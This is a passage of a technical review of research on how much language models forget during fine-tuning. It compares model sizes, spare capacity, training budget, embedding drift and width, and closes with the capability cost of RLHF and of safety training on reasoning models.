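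### Models of 3 to 80 billion parameters

Harmon and colleagues compared published models before and after rounds of post-training, on twelve benchmarks. They counted answers that went from right to wrong (forgetting) and from wrong to right (which they call backward transfer), and corrected both counts for guessing. The table gives their averages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction fine-tuning. The two "share" rows, added to their results, give forgotten answers as a fraction of those the model knew before fine-tuning, and gained answers as a fraction of those it did not know.

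| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before | 50.2% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 72.3% |
| Forgotten | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of known answers forgotten | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Gained | 10.5% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| Share of unknown answers gained | 21% | 27% | 29% | 30% |

A model with over ten times as many parameters as the smallest forgets only 1.8 points less, as a percentage of all questions. But it had far more knowledge to begin with, so the share of that knowledge it forgets is nearly half that of the smallest model. The paper describes backward transfer as rising with scale in one place and falling in others. In points, backward transfer rises slightly from 3B to 7B and then falls, but as a share of what the models still had to learn, it rises throughout.

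The trend with size also depends on the unit for Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain the same base models on code. Forgetting was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend. As a share of prior knowledge, it fell with each increase in size, from 13% to 9%. Size helped most clearly in a light round of training on worked reasoning, where forgetting was 7.7% for the 7B model, 5.3% for the 14B and 3.9% for the 32B.

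In one category, labeled knowledge, forgetting after instruction fine-tuning was higher at 32B than at 3B, even relative to the models' accuracy before fine-tuning. It rose from 6.8% at 3B to 23.4% at 14B, then fell to 15.3% at 32B. However, this category is an odd mixture of miscellaneous facts, reading comprehension and counting objects. In the much broader groups of MMLU subjects, forgetting fell with size, from 8.7% to 5.3% in the humanities and social sciences and from 6.5% to 4.4% in science and technology. The increase in one small category is not enough to conclude that larger models lose more facts.

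Harmon and colleagues studied published models, so they could not ensure that every size had received the same training. They also sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that gets a question right seven times out of ten can appear to forget the answer without any training in between. The correction for guessing does not cover such cases. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that the researchers suspect had hardly changed, still "forgot" 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. Small models are probably less consistent, so some of their extra forgetting may be noise.

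In these data, forgetting depended more on the training than on model size. Four projects trained the same Qwen2.5 7B instruction model on different reasoning data, and forgetting ranged from 7.7% to 17.7%. That range is several times wider than the difference between 3B and 32B under instruction fine-tuning. Some of the worst results came from narrow training on code, after which models sometimes put their answers inside a program or gave a number when the test required a letter. These errors may reflect the format of the answer rather than lost knowledge.

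Thede and colleagues controlled the training better. They fine-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on the same 60,000 instruction examples, once through, with the same settings. They tested a wide range of abilities and found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size. They single out citation as the exception. After instruction fine-tuning, models became worse at naming the right source for a claim, and smaller models lost more of this ability.

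Citation was not quite the only exception. In their detailed results, the losses in mathematics were mainly in small and medium models. So were the drops in willingness to attempt underspecified requests and in how much of the needed information an answer covered, as well as failures to keep to a required output format. They found no size trend in code, reasoning, languages other than English or refusing unsafe requests.

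Seven models from three families are few for detecting such a trend, and the families are unevenly spread across sizes. The large group has a 70-billion-parameter Llama and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen but no Gemma, and the small group, at 4 billion, has no Llama. Gemma was often the most easily damaged family. Instruction fine-tuning lowered its scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3% on average, compared with 4.3% for Llama, while Qwen stayed stable. Large models may therefore seem robust partly because none of them is a Gemma. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen is also a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so its total parameter count overstates its size relative to the others.

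### Forgetting at the same level of new skill

Larger models might forget more under the same training simply because they learn more from it. Kalajdzievski proposed this as the main reason for Luo and colleagues' result. The argument rests on a nearly straight line between forgetting and loss on the new data:

forgetting = s − c × (loss on the new data)

For one set of instruction examples, c was about 1.73, so each further 0.1 nats of improvement on the new data came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting. For a set of news articles, c was about 1.06. If the same line held for models of every size, a larger model would forget more only because it had improved more on the new data, and models of different sizes with the same improvement would forget the same amount.

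Kalajdzievski's experiments cannot establish whether the line stays the same when the base model changes, because they all used Llama 2 7B chat. The paper's title refers to scaling laws, but the parameter count in those laws is the number of parameters tuned, which Kalajdzievski varied by raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256. A 7B model with a larger LoRA adapter has more room to learn the new data, but it does not have a 70B model's knowledge or its way of representing that knowledge.

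Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, come closest to testing how model size affects forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruction models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. For each size, they kept the runs with the best combinations of chemistry accuracy and average score on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and drew a curve through them. The curves allow the sizes to be compared at the same chemistry accuracy, each at its best settings. The larger models started with better general scores, but every size had to give up a good deal of general ability to reach high accuracy in chemistry. Shenfeld et al. conclude that the trade-off is the same at all three sizes.

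This is useful evidence against the idea that a 14B model can learn a narrow task without losing other abilities, but it is less informative about smaller differences between the sizes. The curves appear in a figure without numbers, and "the same trade-off" seems to mean that they all slope downwards, which would be true even if one sloped somewhat more gently. If the curves are parallel, the larger models lost the same number of points from a higher starting score, so they lost a smaller share of their ability. Matching models on final accuracy also favors any that knew more chemistry at the start.

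Shenfeld and colleagues introduce the experiment as a test of earlier claims that forgetting diminishes with size, citing Luo and colleagues. But Luo and colleagues reported that forgetting increases with size. Kalajdzievski cites this finding correctly, as do Harmon and colleagues.

The choice of training method made a much clearer difference in their work than size did. The chemistry experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. At 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on new tasks with little loss elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far training moves a model's answers from those it would originally have given. They measured the distance on the new task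 by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions x:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y|x) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In the language models, a curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small network that classified digits and clothing, such a curve explained 96%, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%.

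To test this further, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which training labels for the digits would give perfect accuracy while changing the small network's answers the least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the new answers are from the old ones, and reinforcement learning seems to help because it starts from answers the model already gives. KL divergence, which measures that distance, might be a better way than the number of training steps to match the amount of fine-tuning across models of different sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

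### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Sizes | What was equal across sizes | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | 5.7M–86.7M (images) | Skill at the new task | Less forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41M–1.27B | Stopping at the best result on new data | Less forgetting |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1B–7.1B | Training | More forgetting |
| Harmon and colleagues | 3B–32B | Nothing (published models) | Slightly less in points, clearly less as a share |
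| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3B–14B | Skill at the new task | Same trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | 4B–80B | Training | No consistent trend |

Of the studies in the table, only Luo and colleagues' reports more forgetting overall in larger models. Nearly all of their BloomZ models fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, so the result reflects the models' starting scores more than how easily they forget. The other five studies differ mainly on whether larger models forget much less, slightly less or no less than smaller ones.

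The range of sizes explains a good part of this. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, increasing size reduces forgetting substantially among very small models but very little among larger ones. With the constants for scientific papers and no old data, going from 41 million parameters to 1.27 billion prevents 0.57 nats of forgetting, while going from 3 billion to 14 billion would prevent less than 0.02. A difference that small would be hard to see in a benchmark average, so Shenfeld and colleagues could have found no change between 3B and 14B even if the formula were exactly right. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since 14 billion is eleven times the largest size Bethune and colleagues trained. The formula may also not apply to chemistry training, because it predicts little forgetting at these sizes, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found a substantial amount in all three models.

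The studies also differ in which old abilities they test. Ramasesh and colleagues obtained their most impressive result on a task the network had just learned, which used the same kind of pictures as the new task. On the original categories, even their largest transformer lost over a third of its accuracy after learning house numbers. The later studies all test abilities from before fine-tuning, which is harder and matters more to people adapting a language model.

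Across these studies, greater size probably reduces forgetting considerably up to about a billion parameters. Above 3 billion, the benefit in points is small and varies by ability, and a developer can gain more by changing the data or the training method than by choosing a larger model. The larger model will usually still keep a greater share of what it knew. That conclusion rests mostly on Harmon and colleagues' published models, whose training was not held constant, so it is less certain than the conclusion about small models.

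These findings apply mainly to full fine-tuning. Bethune and colleagues tuned every parameter and left LoRA for later work, and Kalajdzievski used LoRA on a single model. Thede and colleagues tried several LoRA ranks, but only on their medium-sized models, where higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks and increased forgetting. None of them measured whether LoRA causes less forgetting in larger models, although most people with a large model and a small budget would use LoRA.

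## Spare capacity and training budget as explanations

A larger model might forget less because it has spare capacity, meaning room in its parameters to store new information without overwriting old information. It might also forget less because it gets less training for its size, since researchers usually fine-tune every model on the same amount of data, which gives a larger model fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter. If spare capacity is the cause, forgetting should be worst in models that are small for the amount of pretraining they received. If the training budget is the cause, a larger model's advantage should shrink when developers fine-tune it for longer.

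### Room for new information

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use earlier estimates that a modern language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold 12 to 24 million bits. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, so it could store at most 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits per token. Compute-optimal pretraining, which gets the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing, uses only about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. At 20, the model could store 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. Much of any text follows patterns that a model needs to store only once, so these figures don't measure how much it remembers of each sentence. But they suggest that a small model is nearly full after such long pretraining, and a full model can store something new only by overwriting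 something old.

To test this, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English models on Spanish. While a model learned Spanish, they penalized it for changing its predictions on text that the original model had generated:

total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × KL divergence from the original model's predictions

This is a form of replay (training on old material alongside the new), and λ sets its strength. When pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but when pretrained on 17,000, it got worse at English with every gain in Spanish.

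They also ran a matched-effect comparison, pretraining 6-million-parameter models for different lengths of time and fine-tuning each one to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained for longer forgot more English. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss but forgot severely, while with a strong penalty, the models pretrained longest still hadn't reached it after 100 passes over the data. Those models couldn't learn that much Spanish and keep their English, at least with this method.

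But models also forget when they have spare capacity. In another of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated itself, it retained all four. The model had enough capacity for all the tasks, so a lack of capacity had not caused the forgetting. Capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning can cause far more.

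### Comparing sizes at the same pretraining loss

Marek and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, all pretrained to the same loss and then fine-tuned to the same loss on new text. The larger models forgot less. They got the same result when they pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematics, with and without replay. Replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred capacity from size and loss without measuring how much information the models had stored.

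Matching the pretraining loss also means that the larger model has seen fewer tokens. The usual formula for pretraining loss is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens and the other symbols are constants. If N goes up and L stays the same, D must come down. Suppose that a model with four times the parameters reaches the same loss on a quarter of the data. It has then had one sixteenth as many pretraining tokens per parameter. The comparison changes both size and length of pretraining, so it can't show how much each contributes.

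For Marek and colleagues this is not a serious problem, since a larger model and a shorter pretraining run both leave more spare capacity. However, long pretraining could also make a model easier to damage for a reason unrelated to spare capacity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extended pretraining can lower performance after instruction tuning. It attributes this to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that later changes to the parameters do more harm the longer a model has been pretrained.

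Replay helps to distinguish a full model from a fragile one. If replay protects the old material, a fragile model with spare capacity should be able to learn the new material, whereas a full model should still struggle. Marek and colleagues' most heavily pretrained models did struggle, which favors the capacity explanation at 6 million parameters. But another of their experiments shows that capacity is not the only factor. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all had a loss of 3.2 nats on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less, although all had the same size and starting loss, and so presumably about the same spare capacity.

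Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how extra room could protect information during pretraining. They analyzed a simple network with space for N features, trained on a mixture of tasks. The value of a feature is

u = π × λ

where π is the share of training examples that come from its task and λ is how much the feature reduces the loss on that task. They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest values. Suppose that 99% of the examples come from a common task whose features have λ = 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and 1% from a rare task with a single feature of λ = 1. The rare feature has a value of 0.01. Nine of the common features are worth more than that and the tenth is worth slightly less, so the network needs room for ten features before it can keep the rare one. A smaller network may begin to learn the rare feature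 whenever an example comes up, but training on the common task then erases it.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted examples of an artificial task into the pretraining data at fixed intervals, and between insertions the larger models retained more of what they had learned. The theory also suggests why replay matters so much in fine-tuning, although it was not written for that setting. If the fine-tuning data contain no old material, π is zero for every old task, so old features have no value and extra capacity does not guarantee their survival. A little replay makes π positive, and a model with enough capacity can then keep the old features.

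### How unused tokens drift

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, propose a more specific cause of forgetting. They traced much of it to the output embeddings, the matrix that a model uses to choose the next token. It has one row, w_t, for every token t in the vocabulary. Forgetting happens there in several steps:

1. The model represents the text so far as a vector h and gives each token the score h · w_t. It then converts the scores into probabilities p_t.
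2. The gradient of the loss is (p_t − 1)h for the row of the actual next token and p_t h for every other row. Training therefore raises the score of the actual token and lowers all the others.
3. If the new data are in Korean, many English tokens never appear as the next token. Their rows are only ever pushed down. Each push is tiny, but the pushes all point in similar directions.
4. Adam, the standard training algorithm, changes each parameter by about η × m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and √v is a running measure of its size. If the gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal. The parameter then moves by nearly η at every step, however small its gradient is.
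5. When the model returns to English, the scores of the neglected tokens are too low and its loss is higher.

The constant ε stops Adam from dividing by a number close to zero, and it also shrinks the updates to parameters with very small gradients. Its default value, 10⁻⁸, is too small to have much effect here. A typical output parameter with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸ still takes 83% of a full step. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it would take 0.05% of a full step.

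Two experiments support this account. In five models, Han and colleagues froze the output parameters with the smallest gradients during training on Korean. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the equivalent parameters in the input embeddings made almost no difference. They also raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models. In the eighth, Pythia-160M, this change removed 73% at a low learning rate but failed at the rate that was best for learning Korean, where training became unstable.

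### Are larger models underfed?

Pythia is a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained five of them on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the rise in loss on English and code. The last column gives the result with the higher ε.

| Pythia model | Fine-tuning tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) | Forgetting with higher ε (nats) |
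|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.2469 | 0.00003 | 1.448 | 0.388 |
| 410M | 0.0988 | 0.0001 | 0.664 | 0.373 |
| 1.4B | 0.0284 | 0.0001 | 0.473 | 0.261 |
| 6.9B | 0.0058 | 0.00003 | 0.109 | 0.044 |
| 12B | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 0.101 | 0.035 |

The smallest model received 73 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest and forgot 14 times as much. Han and colleagues conclude that the largest models forget little because they are "underfed", not because they are large. They concede that with a fixed budget, size and tokens per parameter vary together, so these results alone can't separate their effects.

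The stronger evidence for the training-budget explanation comes from giving the same model more data. Forgetting in Pythia-410M rose from 0.325 nats after 40 million tokens of code to 1.270 nats after 400 million at the same learning rate. Longer runs on Korean also increased forgetting in the two largest models. As the budget rose from 40 million to 160 million tokens, forgetting went from 0.238 to 0.305 nats at 6.9B and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats at 12B. But the 6.9B model had already reached 0.311 nats by 80 million tokens, and the 12B model barely changed after 120 million. The falling learning rate towards the end of a run may explain some of this leveling off, but one would expect forgetting to keep rising if large models forgot less only because they had trained on too little data.

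The longer runs also used far fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest model received. With 160 million tokens, the 12B model had about 0.014 per parameter, one eighteenth of the figure for Pythia-160M in the table, and would need about 2.9 billion tokens to match that figure. The results therefore show that more fine-tuning causes more forgetting in a large model, but they do not show that a large model would forget as much as a small one after the same number of tokens per parameter.

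The drift in the output embeddings does not explain the trend with size either. With the higher ε, which suppresses most of that drift, the 160M model still forgot 11 times as much as the 12B model. The mechanism also gives no reason to divide by the number of parameters. A neglected row moves by up to one learning rate per step, so the total drift depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the size of the rest of the model.

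Several other comparisons count against tokens per parameter as the main explanation:

- On code and mathematics, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B with the same budget and learning rate. The larger model had less than a third as many tokens per parameter, but it forgot about as much on code (0.083 versus 0.080 nats) and slightly more on mathematics (0.056 versus 0.043).
- OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, forgot 1.137 nats of its old material in the Korean experiment, more than twice as much as Pythia-1.4B at nearly the same number of tokens per parameter. Its learning rate was three times as high. In a separate run at Pythia-1.4B's rate, it forgot only 0.400 nats, even with 60 million tokens.
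- The amount of training per parameter differed by a factor of 20 between Thede and colleagues' smallest and largest models, which showed no consistent trend in forgetting.

The last comparison is weaker evidence against Han and colleagues' explanation than it appears, because they expect little drift when the new data use the same vocabulary as the old. They measure vocabulary mismatch as the share of tokens in the old text that are rare in the new text. With Pythia's vocabulary, they put that share at 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Within each model they tested, forgetting increased in the same order. However, most of the Korean runs used higher learning rates, which exaggerates the difference. For Pythia-410M on code, raising the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 quadrupled forgetting.

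### Width and feature learning

A larger model may also forget less because the same training changes its internal representations less. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, studied this in image networks by varying their width, the number of units in each layer. In "lazy" training, a network's internal features barely change and it learns mainly by recombining the ones it started with. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. In their equations, the change in a hidden unit's input during training is multiplied by

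γ / √N

where N here is the width and γ is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. In one common setup, γ is 1. The factor is then 1/8 at a width of 64 and 1/64 at a width of 4,096, so a wider network trains more lazily. In another setup, called μP, γ grows in proportion to √N. The two cancel, and the features change by a similar amount at any width.

They trained both kinds of network on a sequence of small image-classification tasks and measured the relative drop in accuracy on the earlier ones. Wider networks forgot less in the first setup but not in μP. If extra units protected old knowledge just by providing more room, they should have helped in both. They also varied the amount of feature learning within μP and found a threshold below which forgetting was low and width reduced it further. Above that threshold, forgetting rose steeply and width no longer helped.

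Their theory shows why room need not matter. With two tasks, forgetting grows at the rate

−Σ Δ₁ K Δ₂

summed over all pairs of old and new examples. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the network's remaining errors on an old and a new example, and K measures how much a training step on the new example changes the output for the old one. Extra width helps only if it makes the sum smaller.

This could also explain why a larger model's advantage might depend on the training budget. Researchers had found that wider networks forget less, but a later study found that this benefit disappears with longer training. When Graldi and colleagues repeated the later experiment, they found that longer training moved the networks further from the lazy regime. A large model might likewise look robust after brief fine-tuning because its features have hardly changed yet.

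The networks in these experiments mostly learned their tasks from scratch, whereas a language model is extensively pretrained. The experiment closest to that situation used tasks that each contained many kinds of image, so the features from the first task were useful for the later ones and hardly needed to change. In that experiment, width reduced forgetting even with strong feature learning. This matches Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that size helped pretrained networks but not networks trained from scratch. It suggests that larger language models could have an advantage when the new task can use features they already have, though nobody has shown that the result carries over from small image networks.

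### Evidence from very small networks and from data order

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, found that forgetting can first rise and then fall as a network grows. They define forgetting without reference to a new task, and measure it by training copies of a network for 40 steps each on answers the network itself would give, then checking how far the predictions move. Since those answers contain nothing new, any systematic change counts as lost information. In networks with one hidden layer, trained on 40 data points, forgetting peaked when the number of parameters roughly matched the complexity of the task, then declined in larger networks.

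A simple capacity explanation would predict the most forgetting in the smallest network, so this result is a reason not to assume a steady trend. A network too small to learn the task has less to lose, much like a language model that starts near chance on a benchmark. But the experiment is so different from fine-tuning a language model that it is only weak evidence about whether forgetting would peak there, or at what model size.

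In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), Harwani and Zheng studied the opposite problem, in which early training makes later learning harder. They trained small image networks on random labels, then trained them four times as long on mostly correct ones. Narrow networks never did as well as networks of the same size that had started with the correct labels. This gap almost disappeared in wide networks, which also reused fewer of the units that had been most active on the random labels. The narrow networks had enough capacity to learn the correct labels when they saw them first, so the gap seems to have depended on how much of that capacity remained usable after the early training.

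Harwani and Zheng trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. At every size, models that began with code, mathematics, German or Finnish still ended up worse at English than models that began with English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity, because they gave the larger models more data. But even the smallest model trained on about 3 bytes of text per parameter, or less than one ordinary token, which is far below the compute-optimal amount. By Marek and colleagues' reasoning, these models should have had plenty of spare capacity.

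A simpler explanation is that the models that began with English saw 2.3 times as much of it. They trained on English for all of the first half and three quarters of the second, while the others saw English only for the same three quarters of the second half. Harwani and Zheng state that training was long enough for the models to converge, but with so little data per parameter, the extra English could easily account for some of the difference.

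### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Fine-tuning models of every size on the same number of tokens per parameter would not distinguish spare capacity from training budget. A model with ten times the parameters has ten times the capacity, but if it trains on ten times as much varied data, it may also have about ten times as much to store. Under both explanations, forgetting should then be similar at every size, provided that the models had used the same fraction of their capacity before fine-tuning. If larger models did forget as much as small ones, this would still count against a benefit from size itself.

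Indirect evidence suggests that larger models would still do better. Under Bethune and colleagues' formula for scientific papers, increasing both fine-tuning tokens and parameters tenfold would reduce the part of forgetting that varies with size by nearly two thirds. Neither explanation therefore seems complete, at least for models of up to about a billion parameters.

Other experiments would give different results depending on which explanation is right:

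| Experiment at a fixed model size | Prediction if spare capacity matters | Prediction if only fine-tuning tokens per parameter matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain for longer, then fine-tune as before | More forgetting | No change |
| Fine-tune on the same number of tokens, but with more distinct facts to store | More forgetting if the model is nearly full | No change |
| Fine-tune with strong replay | Nearly full models still forget or fail to learn | How full the model is makes no difference |

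Marek and colleagues have run versions of the first and third experiments in models with 6 million parameters, and both results support the spare capacity explanation. None of the studies here included the second, which would be especially useful because it holds pretraining and the number of fine-tuning steps constant. To test whether lazy training explains why larger models forget less, researchers could compare models of different sizes after their internal features had changed by the same amount. If the larger models then forgot at least as much as the smaller ones, their advantage probably came from their features changing less.

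A rough calculation suggests that a lack of spare capacity is unlikely to be the main problem in large models. Suppose that fine-tuning on 40 million tokens lowers the loss on that text by 0.5 nats per token, or about 0.7 bits. The model needs to store at most about 29 million bits of new information. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, that is 4% to 9% of a 160-million-parameter model's capacity, but only about 0.1% of a 12-billion-parameter model's. The larger model would run out of capacity only if pretraining had filled it almost completely.

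Larger models still forget under ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that training choices matter more at that scale. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B could forget catastrophically under some settings, but other settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. If the model had lacked spare capacity, no settings should have achieved that. Marek and colleagues found similar evidence in their only experiment with a model of around a billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and replay with the KL penalty almost eliminated the drop on three tests of science and general knowledge.

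Results for LoRA are harder to reconcile with either explanation. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more than smaller ones under LoRA, across a wider range of sizes than Luo and colleagues had tested. Under either explanation, they should forget less, because they have more spare capacity and, on the same data, fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter. LoRA also normally leaves the output embeddings frozen, which prevents the drift that Han and colleagues describe. When Han and colleagues allowed them to change during LoRA training, forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Developers using LoRA therefore can't assume that a larger model will forget less, even if that is true of full fine-tuning.

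## Alignment training: its cost and durability by model size

Alignment training aims to make a model helpful, honest or harmless, which means changing its disposition rather than teaching it a new skill. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to score the answers they prefer higher. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model's high-scoring answers more likely. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before this training minus its score afterwards. If the score rises, the tax is negative, and researchers call it an alignment bonus.

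### Early results from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very mild form of alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before each task, they added a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear trend by model size. Changing the format of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did.

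A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models cannot have lost any of their Python ability. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them. A lower score after training could also reflect confusion rather than lost ability.

When the researchers gave the models toxic text to continue, the prompt also reduced toxicity most in the largest models. Since these models lost less on the programming problems too, they would still lose less than the smaller ones if the prompt reduced toxicity equally in all of them. However, the programming tests used separate versions of the models, fine-tuned on code, and the larger models did not have the same advantage on Lambada.

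Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF across a similar range of sizes and measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA. RLHF made small models less accurate, a decline the researchers call a severe tax. The 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests, which give the model only the question, and scored about the same as before on few-shot tests, which first show it several solved examples. On HumanEval, RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

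Some of this trend may have causes other than size:

- People had mostly compared answers written by 52B models. The preference models may therefore have judged the writing of small models less reliably, and Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the pattern.
- The format of the multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones.
- Askell and colleagues had pretrained every size on 400 billion tokens, which is about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. If Bai and colleagues started from the same models, the small ones probably had much less spare capacity.

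### What a bonus can hide

Alignment training can raise a model's score even while destroying some of its abilities, because it can also help the model use the abilities it already has, for example by making it follow instructions. A zero-shot score measures only the net effect, so a higher one does not rule out damage.

Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot and 70% few-shot before alignment training, and 65% and 67% afterwards. The zero-shot scores show a gain of 5 points. Few-shot prompts include solved examples that already show the model what the task requires, so training has less to add, and the few-shot scores reveal a loss of 3 points.

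Bai and colleagues found no such few-shot loss in their two largest models, at least on average. This is better evidence than the zero-shot bonus that alignment training reduces capability little, but it suggests that ability stayed the same rather than improved. The larger models' zero-shot results improved on every one of the seven benchmarks except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. This is to be expected if the bonus came from better instruction following, which adds little to a model's knowledge of trivia.

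The programming results also suggest that RLHF mostly drew out existing ability. The feedback data contained hardly any code, so RLHF is unlikely to have taught the 52B model to program. Prompting the original code model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF. Still, the RLHF model beat the unprompted original with either one attempt per problem or a hundred. If training had improved the first attempt but removed many less obvious solutions, the advantage should have disappeared with more attempts.

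### The trade-off between reward and forgetting

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the alignment tax during the training of OpenLLaMA-3B. In their main method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, trains on the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Common-sense scores first rose and then fell, so a gain measured early in training could shrink or reverse with more training.

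The last part of alignment training may reduce capability the most. Bai and colleagues found that for much of RLHF, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Doubling the gain would then take about four times the divergence. If forgetting grows with that divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in other fine-tuning, the capability loss would grow faster than the reward.

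Lin and colleagues' best simple remedy was to average the parameters from before and after alignment:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Raising α from 0 to 1 shows the trade-off between reward and ability without further training. At most levels of reward, the averaged models kept more ability than models produced by early stopping, LoRA, or penalties for moving away from the original parameters. Averaging also beat replay of pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, although the replayed text was up to four times as large as the alignment data. Bethune and colleagues had found that a little replay was very effective, but they measured loss on pretraining text, not benchmark scores.

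A refined version, with a different α for different groups of layers, raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a published 7-billion-parameter model, against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Part of the original model's alignment tax was therefore unnecessary for its level of alignment, so the tax measured with an ordinary recipe can overstate the capability loss needed to achieve the same alignment. Lin and colleagues did not compare sizes, since their 3B and 7B models came from different families and were trained differently.

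### Safety training of reasoning models

Few recent studies measure the alignment tax at several model sizes, and most of those cover reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason this way often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. This safety training is narrower than full preference training, for which Thede and colleagues found small capability losses and no consistent trend with size.

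Safety training can still cause a very large loss of capability in a model with 32 billion parameters. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two kinds of data: SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning about a request before the response, and DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short fixed thought and a refusal.

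| s1.1-32B | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

After DirectRefusal training, the model scored below 40.8%, the score of the ordinary model it was built from. It may have lost the ability to reason, or it may have learned to stop thinking after a sentence or two, which would be a change in disposition.

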